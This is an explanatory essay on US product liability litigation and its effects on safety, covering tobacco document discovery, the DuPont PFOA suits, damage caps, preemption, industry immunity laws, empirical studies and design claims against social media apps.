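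Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman with lung cancer, sued in 1983 and died the next year. Her lawyers obtained thousands of pages of internal documents, more than anyone before them, and in 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages against a cigarette company in a smoker's case. An appeals court threw out the award, and in 1992 the Supreme Court allowed only part of the case to be retried. The family dropped the case that November, as Christianson recounts in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*.

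In 1983, three law firms agreed to share the work on a group of smokers' cases, eventually eight, for contingency fees. By late 1992, their accounts showed about $1.2 million in expenses and more than $5 million in lawyers' time, according to *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993). The Cipollone case alone, from the last stage of preparation through the appeals, had cost them more than $650,000 in expenses and about $2.9 million in time. If the award in that case had survived, a one-third fee would have been $133,000.

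A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in a 1988 memo that the company's aggressive use of discovery had made tobacco cases "extremely burdensome and expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers". Paraphrasing General Patton, he added that the way to win was to make the other side spend all of its money, not to spend all of the company's own.

One of the New Jersey firms asked to withdraw from its next case, in which it represented the daughter of a dead smoker. It argued that the public had already got what it needed from the litigation because the documents were out. The daughter replied that this did not help her. The judge refused the request, partly because the firm's earlier work should make the new case cheaper. Spreading costs across cases is supposed to work this way, but it fails if the lawyers run out of money before the later cases pay.

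### Minnesota's 35 million pages

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a former paralegal, made public about 4,000 pages he had copied while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. They described a long legal and public relations campaign to avoid liability. The company sued the University of California, San Francisco, to get copies back but lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

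States began suing the industry in the same year as the leak, to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could tell a jury that Rose Cipollone had chosen to smoke, but the taxpayers who covered smokers' hospital bills had made no such choice. An individual smoker could also die before the case ended, which was not a risk for a state.

Private law firms supplied most of the money and labor. The states hired outside lawyers who paid the expenses and would have absorbed the loss if the suits had failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. State attorneys general can sue over harm to the whole public, but they have small staffs and fixed budgets. Contingency-fee firms can supply the capital if they have a client with a large claim. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross, which sued together in August 1994, hired Robins, Kaplan,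 Miller & Ciresi. The firm eventually received $440 million, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspaper wins access to state's tobacco litigation billing records* (2003), which was about 7% of what its two clients were due.

The Minnesota team sought more discovery, although many lawyers thought the leaked papers had made it unnecessary. The companies resisted almost every request. Their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". They also sent what *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) calls "pure junk", including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The state overcame these obstacles partly by obtaining the indexes that the companies' own lawyers had made of their files. R.J. Reynolds had spent $90 million on its index. The fight over the indexes took 16 months and eight orders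 from the trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, and the industry appealed as far as the US Supreme Court.

Philip Morris had kept sensitive research at a laboratory in Cologne, Germany. A handwritten note in the files of its research director, Thomas Osdene, included instructions to ship documents there and a promise to destroy any important letters sent to his home. Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when the state's lawyers asked about the note. Fitzpatrick ruled that the company could not avoid discovery by leaving files with its foreign affiliates.

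The hardest fight was over privilege, which the companies claimed for more than 230,000 documents. The state argued that they had routed scientific research through lawyers to hide it. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that there was enough evidence of crime or fraud to examine the documents, but said he had not found that anyone had committed either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The companies denied wrongdoing. They had to hand over about 39,000 of the documents in April 1998, near the end of the trial. A congressman also subpoenaed those documents and posted them online, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Congressman Bliley Philip Morris Collection*.

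The tobacco companies settled with Minnesota on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million, to take down their billboards in the state, and to keep the documents open to the public in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. The state's lawyers had copied only 1% or 2% of the pages, and every other state with a suit used that selection. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled. Mississippi's settlement in July 1997 was the first big win against the industry, 43 years after the first suit.

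The Food and Drug Administration relied on the tobacco companies' internal documents in 1996 when it claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Congress did not grant it until 2009, in a law that Viscusi and Hersch trace back to a failed attempt in Congress to settle the states' suits by statute. The Justice Department also used the documents to sue the companies for fraud. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired to mislead the public and ordered them to keep supplying the Minnesota depository, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006).

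Even this archive has gaps. The companies still withhold some papers as privileged or as trade secrets. Japan Tobacco was not part of the settlements and had no duty to publish anything, as *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* points out.

### What the 1998 settlement did to smoking

The remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the industry in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, to restrict marketing to young people and to publish their documents on the internet. In return, the states gave up their claims.

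The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they work much like a tax. Prices rose by 45 cents a pack, or 21%, almost at once. Earlier research implied that each 1% rise in price would cut smoking among pregnant women by between a third of a percent and one percent, so the predicted fall was between

0.33 × 21% ≈ 7% and 1 × 21% = 21%.

*The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* checked this prediction against the records of 10 million births between 1996 and early 2000. It found that smoking during pregnancy fell much less than predicted, after allowing for the existing downward trend. *Trends in the Cigarette Industry After the Master Settlement Agreement* (Capehart, Department of Agriculture, 2001) similarly found that higher prices had reduced overall cigarette consumption, but by less than expected. Both papers covered only the first few years,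 and people may take longer to quit. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in the early 1960s to 14% by around 2020, but the decline began long before the settlement, and taxes and bans on indoor smoking contributed to it.

Smokers also paid for much of the settlement through the price rise. They are poorer than average, and the companies had misled many of them. Within a few years, the companies had raised prices by more than a dollar a pack, well over twice what the payments cost them. Most states spent little of the money on helping people stop smoking, and they now had a financial interest in cigarette sales. Legislatures could have imposed the same tax without paying billions of dollars to lawyers, but they had had 40 years to do so, and a tax would not have made the companies' internal documents public.

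### One farmer's suit against DuPont

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle beside a DuPont landfill near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and his cows were dying. Local lawyers would not sue DuPont, the town's main employer. Tennant found Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Bilott sued in 1998, according to *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023).

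The landfill contained sludge with PFOA, a PFAS chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon and that no federal rule limited. Bilott found a mention of PFOA in the company's papers and asked for everything DuPont had on it. DuPont refused until a judge ordered it to comply, then sent more than 110,000 pages, according to Nathaniel Rich's *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016). Bilott spent months on his office floor putting them in order. Sending that many documents is a good defense against a lawyer who can't afford to read them, but Bilott's firm kept paying him while he did.

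The documents included evidence that DuPont and 3M, which had supplied the chemical, knew of health and environmental effects as early as 1976. In March 2001 Bilott sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page letter with exhibits. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving his findings to the government, and the court refused. The company settled with Tennant later that year for an undisclosed sum. If Bilott had agreed to stay silent in exchange for an earlier settlement, the agencies might have waited years for the evidence.

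The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to report what it knew about PFOA. The company settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. PFOA brought in about $1 billion a year, so the total equaled about six days of revenue from the chemical.

Bilott had meanwhile brought a class action for people whose drinking water contained PFOA. He faced the usual problem of proving what had caused each illness, with little independent research to draw on. Under a 2004 settlement, DuPont paid $70 million, much of which the plaintiffs' side spent on a health survey. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories in return for a few hundred dollars each. Three epidemiologists approved by both sides would then decide which diseases had a "probable link" to PFOA. DuPont agreed not to dispute in later suits that the chemical could cause those diseases,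 and class members agreed not to sue over any others.

The panel took until 2011 to report its first findings. Tennant had died in 2009. By the end of 2012, it had linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and ulcerative colitis. About 3,500 people sued, and their cases went into a coordinated proceeding in Ohio. DuPont lost the first three that went to verdict, and in 2017 it and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled the rest for $670.7 million. That works out at

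$670.7 million / 3,500 ≈ $192,000

per person before legal fees, 19 years after Tennant's suit. The first major win had come after six years, if the 2004 settlement counts as one.

Gaber and colleagues compared 39 of the documents that Bilott obtained with the published research. They found that the industry had studies showing harm at least 21 years before the public did, and they accuse it of suppressing unfavorable results. A collection from a plaintiff's lawyer will contain the most damaging pages, so it is better evidence of what the companies knew than of how they usually behaved. But that selection does not easily explain the delay, during which doctors could not look for the effects of chemicals they had never heard of.

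Regulators moved slowly even when they had the documents. The EPA persuaded manufacturers to phase out PFOA by 2015, but it did not set binding national limits for PFAS in drinking water until 2024, 23 years after Bilott's letter.

Larger plaintiffs had taken over by then. In 2010, Minnesota's attorney general, again with a private firm working for a share of the proceeds, sued 3M over polluted groundwater. 3M settled for $850 million in 2018, and the state published many of the company's internal documents. Hundreds of water suppliers sued over PFAS in firefighting foam, and a federal court in South Carolina coordinated their cases with thousands of others, mostly personal injury claims. In June 2023, just before the first trial, 3M agreed to pay public water systems between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion over 13 years, without admitting liability. The money was for testing and filtering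 water, and people who had become ill from drinking polluted water had to continue their own suits.

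## 1986–2022: limits on liability, and studies of its effect on safety

Industries that lost in court, or expected to, often asked a legislature for protection. Others persuaded the Supreme Court to narrow the rules that plaintiffs relied on. Economists later used these limits to study whether the threat of lawsuits had made people safer. A limit usually took effect on a known date and applied only to some products or states, so economists could compare those with the rest.

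### Caps on damages

State legislatures passed many of their limits after liability insurance prices rose suddenly. Premiums for some commercial policies rose 300% between 1984 and 1986, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in Rubin and Shepherd (2007), *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*. Insurers blamed lawsuits, while their critics blamed falling interest rates, which state legislators could not control and which had reduced what insurers earned by investing premiums.

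California's 1975 law limiting compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases to $250,000 became the model for later damage caps. The state did not raise the limit until 2022. Such caps do not limit compensation for medical bills or lost wages, so they matter less to an injured surgeon than to a child or a retired person, who has no wages to lose. *The Demographics of Tort Reform* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2008) cites studies showing that many limits on liability cut compensation most for women, children, the elderly and poorer people.

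A cap can also leave people without a lawyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a botched operation costs a retired woman $100,000 in medical bills and that a jury would value her pain at $1.5 million. With a 30% chance of winning and a one-third fee, her lawyer can expect

0.30 × $1.6 million × 1/3 = $160,000.

Under the California cap she could win at most $350,000, and the expected fee drops to $35,000. If the case costs $100,000 to prepare, no lawyer will take it, although she still has the same right to sue.

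In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court limited punitive damages nationwide to roughly nine times compensation. State Farm had refused to settle a claim against a customer, Curtis Campbell, for the amount of his insurance, and a jury then held him liable for more. The Utah courts awarded Campbell and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages, partly because of how State Farm had treated customers in other states. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Utah's highest court cut the punitive award to about $9 million.

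That limit is too low for some of the cases Polinsky and Shavell considered in 1998, in which most victims never sue. By their reasoning, if a fraction p of victims win, punitive damages should be 1/p − 1 times compensatory damages. That is 9 times when one victim in ten wins, and 49 times when one in fifty does. If punitive damages are limited to nine times compensation, a company that loses to one victim in fifty pays at most ten times that victim's harm, or a fifth of the harm it does to all fifty.

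### Expert evidence

Plaintiffs usually need scientists to testify about what caused an injury. Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993) made federal judges responsible for screening that testimony before a jury hears it. Two boys with malformed limbs had sued over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug their mothers had taken. Merrell Dow's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found none showing that the drug caused birth defects. The boys' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalysis of other researchers' data.

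The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone had tested an expert's theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method was wrong, and whether the field accepted it. The Court meant to loosen an older rule that admitted only generally accepted methods, but defendants have benefited much more from the decision than plaintiffs. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the judges required evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and the boys lost. Under the same requirement, everyone who got cancer from a chemical that raises the cancer rate by half would lose too.

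The boys probably deserved to lose. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin in 1983, largely because of lawsuits, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. But strict rules on evidence also help companies whose products nobody has studied. People in West Virginia and Ohio who drank water contaminated with PFOA could show which diseases it was linked to only because a settlement with DuPont paid for the research.

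### Vaccines and small aircraft

Congress moved most claims over childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts in 1986. Parents had been suing over brain damage they blamed on the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Manufacturers faced an average of two such suits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). Some manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and health officials feared a shortage.

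Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, families can claim compensation from a government fund, financed by a tax on each dose, without proving that anyone was at fault. If the child had a listed injury within a set time after the vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering, but it normally pays the family's lawyer even if the claim fails. Families must file a claim with the fund before they sue a manufacturer, and since Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011) they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Like the cap on nuclear liability, the scheme gave victims a surer payment in exchange for part of their right to sue. It also means families' lawyers seldom see a manufacturer's files.

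Makers of small aircraft won a narrower exemption. Their spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. A small plane can fly for 50 years, so a company could face a suit over one it had built in the 1940s. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making its small piston-engine planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. The act still allowed suits by people on the ground and suits against manufacturers that had hidden a defect from the aviation regulator.

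The act worked as the industry had hoped. Suits fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to a government report cited in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2008). Cessna resumed production soon after the act passed.

### When federal law displaces a lawsuit

Companies can also argue that a federal safety rule displaces state tort claims. This defense, called preemption, can end thousands of cases at once, however strong the evidence. Preemption is also part of current proposals to limit AI companies' liability.

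Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. The federal rule for that model year let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic protection. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Geier could not sue over the missing airbag. The Court reasoned that regulators had wanted a mix of devices while the public got used to airbags, and that a jury verdict requiring airbags in every car would have interfered with that plan.

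Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. She argued that the label should have warned doctors against that method. Wyeth, the manufacturer, replied that the FDA had approved the label. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for her, six to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Justice Stevens wrote that the FDA has limited resources to monitor the drugs on the market, and that lawsuits can uncover hazards it has missed.

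So a company can still lose in state court if it merely meets a federal minimum, but it may be protected from liability if it uses an option that regulators deliberately left open. Congress can also write preemption into a statute. The Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that it had done so for medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review. As a result, patients may have no claim over a badly designed heart valve, although they do over a badly labeled drug.

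### The gun industry's immunity

New Orleans and Chicago sued gun manufacturers in 1998, and more than 30 cities and counties eventually did the same. Like the states that had sued tobacco companies, some asked the industry to cover the public costs of its products, such as police work and hospital care. Their main argument was that manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to criminals. Many courts rejected the claims, but even a successful defense was expensive, and the industry asked Congress for help. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes other people commit with their products, including suits already in court.

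One of the act's exceptions covers a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby causes the harm. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, and a teacher who survived, used this exception to sue Remington, which owned the brand of rifle the gunman used. They argued that its advertising promoted the rifle for assaults on people, in violation of Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. Connecticut's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, by four votes to three. Remington went bankrupt, and its insurers settled for $73 million in February 2022. The families also secured the right to publish internal documents from the case.

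Mexico was less successful with the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that the case against the manufacturers could not proceed. Justice Kagan wrote that the complaint did not plausibly allege that they had aided illegal sales, rather than merely known that some dealers broke the law. Mexico lost before it could demand the companies' records, which might have shown how much they knew about particular dealers.

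### Contracts that keep customers out of court

Some companies limit lawsuits without legislation, through contracts in which their customers agree not to sue. A standard arbitration clause requires the customer to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. Arbitration has no jury and little discovery, the hearing is private, and the decision does not bind later arbitrators. Many clauses also forbid class actions.

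Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T because it had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce many bans on class actions in consumer contracts, since hardly anyone would bring a $30 claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode the California rule. Companies have since relied on the ruling to block class actions by customers. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court let employers block class actions by workers in the same way.

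Plaintiffs' lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of identical claims on one day. Companies usually promise to pay most of the cost of an arbitration, so the combined fees can be ruinous. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of its couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees alone. Companies have since rewritten their clauses to make mass filings harder. An arbitration clause ordinarily binds only people who accepted the contract, so someone injured by a product they never used can still go to court.

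### Accidental deaths after state limits

In economic theory, limits on liability could either increase or reduce deaths. A manufacturer that expects to pay less for injuries has less reason to prevent them. But lower liability costs can also make medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier to find, and people who know they can't sue may take more care.

Rubin and Shepherd tried to find out which effect is larger by comparing accidental deaths, other than road deaths, across the states from 1981 to 2000. They estimated an equation of the form

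ln(death rate) = β × (limit in force) + controls + state effect + year effect,

with a separate β for each of eight kinds of limit. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between, say, Alaska and Ohio, and the year effect absorbs national trends. For caps on pain and suffering, β was −0.036, which means that the death rate was about 3.5% lower than it would otherwise have been, since e^−0.036 ≈ 0.965.

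Four of the limits were associated with a combined 43,000 or so fewer deaths. Two others, which in different ways let defendants benefit from the victim's own insurance, were associated with about 19,000 more deaths. The net result is the paper's headline figure of 24,000 lives saved. Rubin's earlier estimate for the same years was 14,222, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *State tort reform measures mean fewer deaths*.

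The result weakens in one of the paper's own checks, which gives each state its own trend in case states that limited liability were already getting safer. The benefit of limits on product liability then falls from 3.8% to nothing, and the benefit of stricter proof for punitive damages also disappears. Those two limits had accounted for more than 28,000 of the estimated lives saved. Only the increase in deaths from one of the two insurance rules remains statistically significant at the 5% level.

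One state's limits were also unlikely to change product design much, because manufacturers sell the same products in all fifty states. Any real effect probably came through doctors and hospitals, which are local, but the data cannot show this. The association reverses for road deaths. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) linked state limits to about 7,500 additional deaths.

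Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found fewer accidental deaths after states changed the rule that any one of several wrongdoers can be made to pay all the damages. Their explanation, almost the opposite of Rubin and Shepherd's, is that the change saved lives by putting liability on more of the people who could prevent accidents. Under the old rule, a careless party could leave a richer one to pay, so it had less reason to be careful.

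### Pilots who could no longer sue

The 1994 aircraft law allowed a cleaner experiment. A manufacturer makes its design choices long before a plane turns 18, so any change at that age must come from the people who own and fly the plane. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this to test for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost.

For the 2008 version of their paper, Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 from more than 210,000 aircraft and followed it from 1982 to 2003. Once the manufacturer was no longer liable, the probability that a plane would have an accident in a given year fell by about 11%. The estimate was nearly the same for planes whose manufacturers stopped being liable in 1994 and for those that turned 18 later. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if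 the law caused the drop. A simpler comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15%, which was not statistically significant. Tabarrok put the published figure at 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners flew the older planes less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Part of the drop in accidents therefore came from less flying, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly. Pilots already risk their own lives on every flight, so it is a little hard to believe that they pay so much attention to whether their families could sue the manufacturer.

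The study deliberately holds the manufacturer's choices fixed, but product liability is supposed to improve those choices. So even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not show that liability fails to make planes safer. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, looked at manufacturers and argued that liability had made flying more dangerous by making new planes too expensive. They estimated that the aging of the fleet raised accident rates by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. But other factors, such as recession and a glut of used planes, also hurt sales of new ones, so liability may be only partly responsible for the aging.

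### Liability and new products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), the best-known early study of the subject, found that liability usually increased research spending among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies often warn that liability will stop them from developing new products, but the study found lower research spending only where liability costs were very high. At low to moderate levels, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. This fits the idea that firms facing lawsuits look for safer designs, but a comparison of different firms at one time cannot prove it. A drug company, for example, may have both high liability costs and a large research budget because of the products it makes, without one causing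 the other.

The 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, provided better evidence about very high liability. Vitek's implants had injured patients, and many of them sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Implants were a tiny market for DuPont and other large chemical companies, which began refusing to supply implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used patents to measure the effect on implants not involved in the lawsuits, such as heart valves.

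In a 2019 draft of the paper, Galasso and Luo estimated that implant patents fell 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily find other suppliers. Congress exempted suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Patents are an imperfect measure, since some of the lost implants might have harmed people too. But this is good evidence that liability can do damage when it falls on a company that earns little from a product and did not design it.

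Suits against the manufacturers themselves had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of suits lasted about seven years on average, and while they were active, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same type. Their patenting did not slow, and their applications for device approval recovered after the suits ended. Devices they introduced during or after the litigation were less likely to be involved in reports of death or injury. This is some of the most direct evidence that lawsuits lead to safer products, although the companies may have chosen to sell simpler devices.

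The studies each measured a different response, so they conflict less than they appear to. Pilots became more careful without a right to sue, and device makers sold safer products after people sued them. The jaw implant case also fits Viscusi and Moore's finding that liability encourages research until the liability becomes very large. None of the studies adds up all the effects, so none shows whether product liability as a whole saves lives.

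### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability often isn't worth its cost. They reason that customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already require many precautions, so liability deserves credit only for the safety it adds. Studies of small aircraft, cars and the DPT vaccine found no measurable improvement in safety from liability. Insurance already compensates many victims, and the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

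*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) replies that a handful of weak studies cannot justify getting rid of a body of law. Goldberg and Zipursky say aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because unsafe planes tend not to fly and biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine. John Graham's car study did find that liability contributed to several safety improvements or sped them up. Lawsuits also produce some of the news that customers and regulators react to, so the effects of lawsuits, customers and regulators cannot be separated neatly.

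Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that lawsuits give power to injured people, who can make a manufacturer answer in court but cannot make a legislature or an agency act on their behalf. This power is a benefit even when the manufacturer would have made the same product anyway.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), the economists Polinsky and Shavell call much of this criticism an attack on a straw man, since they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They add that their critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates, and do not discuss what the system costs.

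Polinsky and Shavell are right that the evidence of a safety benefit was thin in 2010. But their case depends on customers and regulators knowing about the danger. Smokers and the neighbors of DuPont's plant did not know what was in the companies' files until lawsuits made it public. The vaccine example is also weaker than it looks. Japan had a safer whooping cough vaccine from 1981, but American infants did not routinely get one until the 1990s. Neither the lawsuits of the 1980s nor the market nor the FDA brought it to them quickly.

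Their skepticism also has limits that matter for new technologies. They consider liability more useful where regulation is weak, and most useful for protecting strangers, such as people living near a chemical plant, who cannot punish the company by buying elsewhere. However, Viscusi warns in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that courts may judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones, and so discourage new products that are safer overall.

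### Whether courts change society

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that judges can rarely bring about social change by themselves, because they depend on precedent, seldom defy the other branches for long, and have no money or police to enforce their orders. His main example is school segregation. Ten years after the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in Brown v. Board of Education (1954), only about 1% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. By the early 1970s about 90% did. Rosenberg gives most of the credit to Congress, which let the government withhold money from segregated schools in 1964 and greatly increased federal school funding in 1965.

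In this view, lawsuits can even do harm, because they take money and talent that a movement could have used for politics, and because victories provoke opponents. In the gun cases, for example, the cities won little in court, and the industry came out of the dispute with a new immunity.

Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) argues that Rosenberg looks for the effects of lawsuits in the wrong place. McCann studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs held mostly by women, and interviewed many of the activists. The campaigns won few lasting victories in court. In 1983 a public employees' union won a ruling that Washington State had discriminated against workers in these jobs, but an appeals court reversed it two years later. By then the case had drawn attention and new members to the cause, and state officials were worried about further litigation. The state settled within months of winning the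 appeal, for raises worth roughly $100 million.

The two books address partly different questions. Rosenberg asks what a court's ruling changes if nobody else acts, and McCann asks what a campaign can do with a lawsuit, including one it loses. McCann's evidence is weaker, since activists have reasons to remember their lawsuits as useful, and groups ruined by a failed case were harder to find and interview. Still, McCann's account fits the asbestos and tobacco litigation better than Rosenberg's theory does. Smokers lost in court for four decades, but the documents from their cases and the states' suits helped change how the public and the government saw the industry. Rosenberg could fairly reply that cigarettes stayed free of FDA regulation until Congress acted in 2009.

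## 2021–2026: design claims against social media companies

Congress protected internet companies from lawsuits in 1996, when the industry was only a few years old. A New York court had held an online service responsible for its users' posts because it deleted some offensive messages and not others, which gave services a reason to delete nothing. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Judges read this broadly and, for the next two decades, dismissed most suits over harm on these platforms before discovery, so plaintiffs rarely saw the companies' files.

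### A filter that recorded speed

In May 2017, three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles per hour before their car ran off the road and hit a tree, killing all three. Minutes before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat to record their speed. The app's Speed Filter put a user's real speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies without telling them how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would win one. The parents of two of the men sued the app's owner, Snap, alleging that it should have known about this belief from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit.

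The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021). Section 230 protects a company only if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the claim concerns information that someone else provided. Snap met only the first condition. Judge Kim Wardlaw reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and that Snap could have made the product safer without changing anything its users posted. She added that the parents could not hold Snap liable for showing the men other people's speeding videos.

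The decision removed the immunity but left open whether the filter had caused the crash. Snap withdrew the filter the next month. *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), by the law professor Eric Goldman, criticizes the decision and recounts that the trial judge had dismissed the case because the filter's purpose was to produce content for users to publish. Still, Lemmon was a fairly easy case, because the danger came from the driving, whether or not anyone saw the picture. The design of a feed is much harder to separate from the posts in it.

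### Whether an app is a product

By 2023, many families had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over children's depression, eating disorders and suicides. The California cases were coordinated before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. In a 300-page joint complaint, the families alleged that the apps delivered "likes" at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine pays out, and used endless feeds and late notifications to keep children looking at advertisements. The families also proposed 22 safer designs, including real age checks and feeds that end.

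In October 2023, Kuhl dismissed every product-liability claim in *Social Media Cases*. She reasoned that California's two tests for a defective design, from *Barker v. Lull*, assume that a product is a fixed thing with a known purpose. Everybody expects a lawn mower to cut grass, but a grandmother may expect an app to show her pictures of her grandchildren while a business expects it to find customers, and the algorithm gives each of them something different. Kuhl also thought that product liability solved problems these families did not have, because they dealt directly with the companies and were complaining about features the companies had allegedly built on purpose, not hidden flaws.

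She let the families sue all the companies for negligence, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for fraudulent concealment. A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the federal cases in Oakland, ruled that the companies owed their users a duty as makers of products, according to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms’ effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023). Her ruling meant that the same app could count as a product in the Oakland cases even though it did not in the Los Angeles ones.

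Losing strict liability probably hurt the California families less than it would have hurt Ford's customers. The families now had to prove carelessness, but their best evidence was always going to be what the companies knew, which is central to a negligence case.

### Design and content

The families' weak point was that some of their injuries seemed to come from posts. The complaint blamed the apps' design for anorexia, for example, but it also described posts that glorify being thin. Kuhl asked which duty the company had allegedly broken. Even if a post contributed to an injury, the company has no immunity if its duty did not require it to monitor or remove the post. She later applied the same rule to the families' expert witnesses. Mekelburg reported in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that she allowed them to testify about harmful design as long as the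 families did not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist".

The companies also relied on the First Amendment. Kuhl cited a 1975 California case in which a radio station was held liable for a fatal crash after its contest sent listeners racing through city streets for a prize. The station was liable for creating the danger, even though it had done so through speech.

In *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* (2024), Goldman disagreed "vigorously" with both judges and wondered whether their rulings would survive an appeal. Critics argue that an endless feed of dull videos would addict nobody, so a claim about the feed is really a claim about the videos. This objection is strong against suits over recommendations but weaker against suits over midnight notifications or missing age checks.

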